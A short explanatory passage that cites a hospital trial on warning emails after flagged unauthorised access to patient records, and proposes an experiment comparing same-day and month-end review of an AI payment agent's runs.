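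Hospitals offer better evidence on whether reviewing logs changes behaviour. A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2022 followed 444 employees of a large US academic medical centre after monitoring software flagged them for unauthorised access to patients' records. About half received an email warning the same night. Of those, 2% accessed records without authorisation again, compared with 40% of those who got no email.

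The software logged both groups, so the warning, not the logging, made the difference. The trial wasn't formally randomised and covered only one hospital, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. A warning email also works on people who fear losing their jobs, and that fear doesn't affect a payment agent. To measure the benefit for agents, a firm could review a random half of its payment runs on the same day and the rest at the end of the month, then compare how many suppliers were left unpaid in each half and for how long.
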